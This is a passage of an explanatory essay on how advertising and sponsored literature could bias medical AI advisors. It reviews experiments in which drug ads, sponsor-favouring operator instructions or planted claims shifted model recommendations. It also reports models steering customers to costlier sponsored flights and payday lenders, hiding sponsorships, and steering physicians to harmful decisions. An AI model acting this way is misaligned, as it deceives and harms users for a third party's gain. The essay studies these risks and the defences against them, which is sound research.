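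There is no good evidence that anyone has sold the answers of a medical AI advisor in this way. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026) looked for research on whether chatbots steer people towards options that earn money for the chatbots' owners, and found none that demonstrated it (*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*). OpenEvidence promises that advertisers "cannot and will never be able to" influence its content.

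The company has strong reasons to keep that promise. Its advertising is valuable only while doctors trust its answers enough to keep asking questions, and one leaked contract could destroy a business worth $15 billion. The law is another deterrent. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, officials from the US health department's inspector general's office warned in 2020 that commercial abuse of clinical decision support could lead to criminal prosecution. The Anti-Kickback Statute, the law in the Practice Fusion case, could also apply if an AI advisor's operator took money to recommend drugs that Medicare pays for.

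The promise is still hard for outsiders to check. The policy does not provide for independent inspection, and the company may change it at any time by posting a new version. Practice Fusion had made a similar promise in its contract with Purdue. An AI advisor would be harder to inspect than the pain alert, which showed every doctor the same ten options. An advisor writes a new answer to each question, so a slight preference for one drug would be visible only across many answers.

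Advertising could influence the answers even if no advertiser paid to change them. If OpenEvidence considered listing the cheapest equivalent drug at the top of every answer, doctors and insurers might welcome it, but the companies that buy the advertisements would not. Managers could reject the feature without any advertiser asking. This is speculation about incentives, but separating the advertising system from the answer system would not prevent such a decision, because the same managers are responsible for both.

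Researchers could use difference-in-differences, the method Larkin used on academic hospitals, to test whether advertising influences the advisor's answers. They would ask it the same questions before and after a drug's advertising campaign began, and compare the change in the drug's share of answers with the change for drugs whose makers were not advertising. The test would not be conclusive, because a company might start advertising just as good trial results appeared, and those results would legitimately raise the drug's share.

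### Shaping the literature an advisor retrieves

Drug companies can affect OpenEvidence's answers without paying OpenEvidence. Its answers draw on published research, much of which drug companies fund. Separating advertisements from answers does not prevent this influence, because a sponsored trial in a medical journal counts as evidence rather than advertising.

OpenEvidence's reliance on leading journals protects it from some bad information, such as anonymous web pages that praise a drug, but not from selective publication. An advisor that faithfully summarised the journal articles on older antidepressants would have told doctors that the drugs worked better than they did. If it had counted every article citing the 1980 letter on opioid addiction as separate evidence, it would have made the same mistake as many doctors.

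In July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the strength of the studies cited beneath each answer. Grading could help with a weak source like the opioid letter if it shows a busy doctor that a claim rests on a few lines about hospital patients, but it cannot reveal a trial that a drug company never published.

An AI advisor could handle this problem better than most doctors. It could search trial registers for studies without published results and compare each article's main outcome with the one planned in advance. Few doctors have time for that. The information is public for many recent trials, so progress depends mainly on whether operators build the check and show what it finds.

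Crossman and colleagues argue that a wealthy person or organisation could also manipulate general chatbots that read the open web, by flooding the internet with articles, reviews and AI-generated text until a product seemed to have widespread support. Someone who asked a chatbot for the best eye surgeon in Australia might then receive the name of the one with the most promotional pages. A search engine would show several competing results, while a chatbot may combine them into one confident recommendation. The argument is plausible, but Crossman and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had done this successfully.

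Pharmaceutical marketing firms already sell help with getting a company's material into AI answers. The existence of these services shows that drug companies want this kind of influence, but not that the services work, and the firms selling them have a reason to exaggerate. Drug companies have distorted the medical literature, and AI advisors rely on that literature, but nobody has measured how much of the distortion reaches doctors through an AI advisor, or whether those doctors would have come across the same articles anyway.

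### What audits of AI health advice have found

Researchers have tested medical chatbots mostly for accuracy. Stenlund mentions a Mayo Clinic study in which OpenEvidence gave correct, evidence-based recommendations in all five patient cases, though it had less effect on treatment decisions. In other research, general models from Google and OpenAI outperformed it on some clinical tests. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that a July 2026 study found OpenEvidence and three competitors all risked leaving out important safety information. Such omissions are also relevant to commercial influence, but these findings don't indicate that money caused the omissions.

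The largest recent audit of recommendations covers mental health. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 short case descriptions, most of them of conditions such as depression, insomnia and schizophrenia. They wrote each case in the words of a clinician, a relative and a patient, and followed it with one of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medications. They put every version to 41 language models three times:

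*19 cases × 3 speakers × 5 questions × 3 repeats × 41 models = 35,055 answers*

Another model then extracted every treatment named in the answers, and people checked a sample of its work. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same cases. Models mostly recommended the treatments they rated well. But when the question asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, they more often suggested options they rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. Asking for a drug evidently makes a model more likely to name one, even when no company is involved.

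The audit reportedly found more brand names in answers to patients than in answers to clinicians. Marketing is one possible explanation, since decades of advertising have made brand names familiar and models learn from text that contains them. But patients also use brand names in ordinary conversation, and a model may be matching the way they talk. The audit's design cannot separate these explanations, because the style of writing changed along with the speaker. The clinician's version was always in clipped medical language and the patient's in casual, misspelled sentences. Using a brand name also doesn't necessarily mean recommending the brand, since people often say "Prozac" when they mean any version of the drug.

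This audit also could not have detected paid answers. Flathers and colleagues did not test OpenEvidence. They sent their questions directly to eight developers' models, without a system prompt. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it leaves out the operator's instructions, which are one of the places where a payment would take effect.

Wójcik and colleagues argue that researchers should test the whole service that a patient or doctor uses, including its sources, its links and what it makes easy to do next. In their example, two chatbots both advise someone to see a clinician, but one also offers a booking with an affiliated clinic one click away. An audit of the text would find no difference between them. One study in their review found health answers with safe text but a link to something that did not match it.

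Their conclusion that nobody has demonstrated steering for profit depends on very little research. They searched over two days in July 2026, did not attempt a systematic review, and found only five studies that directly tested health chatbots. Just two dealt with commercial bias. One of these, by Falahee and colleagues, recorded chatbots repeatedly choosing branded medicines but did not test whether commercial influence was the reason.

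The other study, by Tan and colleagues, found chatbots' answers less commercially biased than the results of ordinary internet search. A chatbot may therefore be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise have searched the web, though that advantage could shrink as chatbots take on advertising. The study does not show how an advertising-funded tool for doctors compares with one that hospitals pay for.

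## Experiments with promotional material and language models

There is no good evidence that anyone has paid to influence the answers of a medical AI advisor, but researchers can test how easily promotional material would change them. Such experiments avoid the main weakness of the research on doctors, where companies choose which doctors to visit and buy meals for. Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, with and without an advertisement, and a consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from the advertisement.

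Some experiments add promotional text to the material a model reads, much as a sales representative leaves a leaflet with a doctor. Others ask the model in its system prompt to favour a sponsor, which is closer to what Purdue bought from Practice Fusion. Developers train models to follow an operator's instructions, so a model that follows a request to favour an airline might still ignore that airline's advertisement.

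### Drug advertisements before a patient's case

The closest parallel to detailing is a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Mahmud Omar, a physician who studies medical AI, led it with colleagues from Mount Sinai in New York and Harvard. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each case appeared either alone or just after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement, with nothing else changed. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026). The advertisement described its product but did not ask the model to recommend it.

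Models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The study collected 258,559 answers, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds ratio is about 1.7, the same as DeJong and colleagues found for doctors who had accepted one meal promoting the blood pressure drug nebivolol. The two figures measure different things, since the doctors prescribed over several months and the models chose immediately after reading the advertisement.

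The average conceals large differences between developers, which Jeannot reports.

| Models | Increase in choice of the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Three Gemini models (Google) | More than 20 points |
| GPT models (OpenAI) | 3 to 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | No clear effect |

In four combinations of a model and a case, the advertised drug went from 0% to 100% of answers. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure. A model often gives the same answer each time it receives the same question, so if two drugs are almost tied, a small push can change every answer. A jump from 0% to 100% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the advertisement overcame a strong preference.

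The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations between treatments that were all reasonable for the patient. They did not clearly increase recommendations of plainly inferior drugs or of supplements unsupported by evidence. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026) also notes that the altered recommendations did not breach clinical guidelines. This limits the medical harm but makes the influence hard to detect, because a doctor who checks whether the answer is acceptable will find that it is.

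Readers of the answers would have seen little sign of the advertisement's influence. When models could explain their choices freely, only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the advertisement, with rates from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. This difference probably overstates the copying, because an explanation for choosing a drug will list some of its advantages even without an advertisement.

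The experiment used a single advertisement and a single question in each conversation, and did not cover specialised medical tools. It also put the advertisement directly into the text the model read, which a commercial service need not do. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements in ChatGPT apart from the answers. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* that Google now allows advertisements for some pharmaceutical products in its AI search features. If only the user sees the advertisement, it cannot affect the answer in the way Omar and colleagues measured. The result applies to promotional text that reaches the model, such as text on a web page it retrieves.

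The two fuller accounts of the study disagree about its funding. Shryock reports support from the US National Institutes of Health, while Jeannot writes that it had no funding. Neither mentions money from a drug company.

### Brand preferences without an advertisement

A model may favour a brand even when its input contains no promotion. A team led by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University asked five leading models to choose between drug products with the same active ingredient. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports that the models overwhelmingly favoured familiar brands. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and, in a simulation, would have substantially increased drug spending.

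This result shows why a recommendation can be medically acceptable and still costly. But the study does not show that marketing created the models' preference. A product that has been on sale longer will appear in more articles, patient leaflets and ordinary conversations, and models learn from all of them.

The agreement between the five models is also weaker evidence for a brand than it seems, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. A patient who asks several of them for a second opinion may get the same bias from each.

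### An instruction to favour sponsored airlines

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the operator wants them to favour a sponsor. They set up a fictional flight-booking assistant whose owner earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to prioritise those airlines but did not require it. When a customer asked for a flight on a particular route and date, the model could recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

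The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They picked the sponsored airlines at random each time, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The highest rates included 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 70% for Qwen 3 Next. GPT-5.1 recommended it in 50% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

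The models received a legitimate-looking request from the business using them, and many partly complied, so these rates do not measure how gullible the models are. Wu and colleagues reply that the prompt left the decision open, so a model that chose the cheap flight was not disobeying. Two other wordings of the instruction did not significantly change the average rate, which suggests that the result did not depend on one badly chosen phrase.

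Gemini's results suggest that resisting an operator and resisting an advertisement are separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the sponsored airline less than most models did, but Omar and colleagues found that drug advertisements influenced the Gemini models most. The studies differed in subject and task, so the contrast is only suggestive. Even so, a model that does well on one kind of test should still be given the other.

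In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues measured how models weighed the customer's money against the company's. They varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and fitted this equation to the recommendations:

*log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = base tendency + β × (cheaper fare − dearer fare) ÷ customer's wealth + γ × commission rate × dearer fare*

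The first bracket is negative because the sponsored flight costs more. A model with a high β therefore recommends that flight less often when the extra cost is a larger share of the customer's wealth. In an invented example, an extra $300 is 30% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but 0.15% for someone with $200,000. A model with a high γ recommends the sponsored flight more often when the company earns more from it.

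Almost all the models had a moderate or high base tendency to recommend the sponsor. Most also responded to the cost to the customer, but their response to the commission was less consistent. For many models, a sponsor that paid 1% might receive about as much help as one that paid 20%. Carey, Lieber and Miller similarly found that doctors' prescribing rose nearly as much after small payments as after payments of all sizes. But some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased their recommendations.

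### Richer and poorer customers

The prompts in the main experiment also contained clues to the customer's social position, such as their occupation. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. The gap was around 60 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro but only two for Claude 4.5 Opus.

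An unnecessary $300 matters less to a rich person, which could be a defense of this pattern, but nobody had told the customers that the recommendation they asked for would depend on how much they seemed able to pay. Letting models reason step by step before answering widened the gap. The rate rose by 17.5 points for privileged customers and fell by 9 for disadvantaged ones, though the fall could be due to chance.

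Models also sometimes recommended the more expensive flight to customers who could not afford it. They did so in 21.4% of trials on average when the customer had enough money only for the cheaper flight, and in 31.5% when the customer could afford neither. Some of the weaker models may not have noticed that the customer could not pay.

In a separate test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model suggested a sponsored alternative. With reasoning on, Llama 4 Maverick suggested one to 53% of disadvantaged customers and 31% of privileged ones, and Qwen 3 Next had almost the same gap. A medical advisor could draw similar conclusions from a patient's job or insurance, though Wu and colleagues did not test one.

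Some of the figures in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* conflict. For example, in the text, Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight with 28% of the disadvantaged customers in this last test, but in a table the rate is 56% with reasoning and 82% without. The broad pattern across many models is more reliable than the rate for any one of them.

### What the models left out

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the price, length or stopovers of either flight. But when models brought up the sponsored flight unasked, they left out its price in 21% of answers on average and failed to mention the sponsorship in 65%. Most of the missing prices came from older or weaker models such as GPT-3.5, but even the most capable models often failed to disclose the sponsorship.

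The researchers also tested whether models would promote a service likely to harm the user. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. Under the prompt's instructions, the model was to do so only when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders in at least 60% of answers. The table compares five models on three of the tests.

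| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Did not mention the sponsorship | Suggested the payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the more expensive flight and almost never suggested the lender, but it was also the least likely to disclose a sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast had the opposite pattern. Wu and colleagues call the missing disclosure "concealment". A model may just have omitted a detail nobody asked for, but the customer lacks the information either way.

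GPT-5.1 did better on another test, so no single score can describe how well a model handles a conflict of interest. In this test, a student asked for help with a maths problem while the system prompt encouraged the model to promote study services when they would help. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised a service in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

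*Ads in AI Chatbots?* mostly used mild instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the operator told models to persuade customers to choose sponsored books. The models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They added caveats and warnings to the other books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Outright false claims were only 3 points more common for the sponsored books.

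A check for factual errors would therefore have missed most of the bias, as it would with a sales representative who shows a doctor only favourable trials. In a version that called for subtler persuasion, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, but the gap in caveats was still 38. A customer would have to compare many descriptions to notice that most of the caveats were about unsponsored books.

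### Ratings, expert language and false medical claims

A company that cannot change an operator's instructions may still be able to influence the documents a model reads. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested how models use doctors' profiles. The researchers varied the details in each profile randomly and independently, so they could estimate the effect of each one. A typical profile had a 20% chance of being chosen.

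| Change to the profile | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 points |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 points |
| More recent reviews | +3.8 points |

Ratings can contain useful information, so an advisor should give them some weight. But a higher rating helped a doctor more than a $100 cut in the fee, which gives doctors a strong reason to improve their ratings by any available means. The seven models were mostly small, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and the largest commercial models may respond differently to the same details.

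*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) studied which brands language models recommend. Models tended to recommend established brands, but in direct comparisons they reliably chose a rival whose marketing text claimed authority, including through invented clinical evidence. The researchers estimated that such language helped a product as much as an extra 0.17 points on its rating. They cite Filandrianos and colleagues, who had found that claims of authority influenced models more than discounts or warnings of limited supply.

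The gain is small, but the text costs almost nothing to write. *Incumbent Advantage* also found that brands face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand gains by using the language whatever the others do. If they all use it, their advantages largely cancel out and the documents available to the model become less reliable.

Language models can also repeat false claims that appear in a trusted format. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested nine models. The researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and added one invented recommendation to each. One summary told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Several models passed on this unsafe advice as valid, according to HLTH (2026).

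In a study that Mount Sinai says used more than a million prompts, models also repeated false claims taken from health discussions on social media. MedBound Times' *AI Medical Chatbots Suggested Rectal Garlic Insertion for Immunity* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts for what seems to be the same study, so the exact scale is uncertain.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this result appears to conflict with Omar's finding that advertisements did little to make models choose inferior treatments. Omar's models had to choose the best of several drugs for a patient, which encourages them to draw on other information about those drugs. A model given a discharge summary has good reason to treat it as a doctor's accurate account. Labeling a text as an advertisement may also have made models less likely to follow its worst suggestions.

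Journal articles about sponsored trials look as authoritative as a hospital record and can be as one-sided as an advertisement, though every number in them may be correct. To measure the effect of spin, a researcher could give a model two versions of the same abstract, one that stresses a favourable secondary result and one that begins with the failed primary outcome. Both versions would report the same trial results, so any difference in the model's recommendation would come from the presentation. The gabapentin articles and the plans written before those trials would be suitable material.

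Testing how models respond to a trial's funding is harder, because the model that discounts a trial most for its funding would not deserve the best score. Researchers could give models the fictional summaries that Kesselheim gave to doctors. A more informative test would vary the funder, the size of the trial and whether it followed a published plan, and check that models discounted the results less when there was less room for selective reporting.

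### Whether doctors notice biased advice

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would act on a model's biased recommendations. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked on serious brain injuries and illnesses, and asked them to make decisions about anonymised cases with the model's help. Each physician used the same model under two hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones.

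Physicians made the harmful decision 2% of the time with the helpful version and 49% with the harmful one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected that it was systematically steering them.

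The 47-point difference is between good and bad guidance, so it is probably larger than the difference between bad guidance and none. The physicians also knew that no real patient would suffer, but they were working in their own field, where they should have been good at recognising a bad decision. A drug company would usually want an advisor to choose its product from several acceptable ones, as in Omar's experiment, rather than recommend something harmful. A doctor would have even less reason to object to an acceptable product.

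Citations can make physicians more likely to accept a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to accept a correct answer (77% against 34%). But physicians who had been right were much less likely to reject an incorrect one (35% against 92%).

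Wrong answers with a citation may also have been more plausible in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding is relevant to tools such as OpenEvidence, which cite medical journals beneath their answers. Jeannot advises doctors to ask a model for its sources and check them. Checking matters most, because an unopened citation may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

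### Defences that researchers have tested

The most successful defence so far is for the user to ask the model to produce a neutral comparison table first. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats Wu's experiments with twelve models. Its estimate of GPT-3.5's base tendency to recommend the sponsor was within four percentage points of the original. Adding the table request, about thirty tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), to the customer's message removed the bias towards sponsored recommendations in every model tested.

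The table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side, and a model that has just written that one flight costs twice as much is less likely to recommend it. The method did not solve the problem of harmful products. Someone in debt who asks for help has no list of similar options to compare, and may not know that the suggested lender is unusually expensive. The method also depends on customers knowing to ask for it.

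Choosing a drug is harder than choosing between two flights that differ only in price, because drugs also differ in benefits, side effects and the quality of the evidence. A table could still make a cheaper equivalent easier to notice. But if the model fills in the table from an advertisement or a selective set of trials, the table will repeat their bias while looking neutral. The method has not been tested in medicine and may not work as well there.

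Operators can also change their own instructions, but the effect varies by model. Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, only in the company's, or to weigh both equally. Most models' recommendations shifted in the intended direction, though many models still recommended the sponsored flight fairly often when told to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often under almost every version of the instruction, often more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it less often under all three instructions. The experiment does not explain why the models responded differently, so an operator would have to test any protective instruction on the model it uses.

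Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a short built-in warning meaningfully reduced how often chatbots repeated invented medical details. The study appeared in August 2025 and tested older models. A warning can tell a model to look out for false details, but warning it about accurate but selected evidence is harder because nothing in the text is wrong.

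Labels alone seem to be weak protection. The advertisements in Omar's experiment were clearly labelled, and models still chose the advertised drug more often. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models that had to disclose the sponsorship used almost the same sales techniques as before, and some presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. People who read a disclosure in the coin-jar experiments also failed to discount the advice enough. But Omar compared labelled advertisements with no advertisements. Unlabelled ones might have had a larger effect, so the experiment can't show how much the labels helped.

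Training may offer better protection, since models from different developers responded differently to the same advertisement. But none of these experiments compared two versions of a model that differed only in their training, so they cannot show what made the Claude models more resistant. Greater size is not enough, because in Wu's flight test larger models favoured the customer more in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly more in the GPT family, but less in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

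Results on newer models are limited. Omar's study found no clear effect of drug advertisements on Claude Opus 4.6, a successor to the Opus 4.5 that Wu and colleagues tested. That is encouraging, but Wu's team used a different task, involving sponsored flights. Omar's team tested versions from February 2026, and all three developers have released newer models since.

Omar and colleagues recommend that developers and health systems keep promotional material separate from clinical advice and test their systems with and without it. Separation is the simplest protection against advertisements, because text that never reaches the model cannot change its answer. It does not protect against a biased trial in a medical journal, because the model needs published trials to answer clinical questions.

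Comparing a model's answers with and without promotional material could detect bias whatever its cause, and a model can answer thousands of test questions in a short time. But a hospital that buys a finished service usually cannot see the system prompt or remove a sponsor's material from it. To run the comparison, the hospital would need the operator to supply a version of the service without that material, and could make this a condition of the contract.
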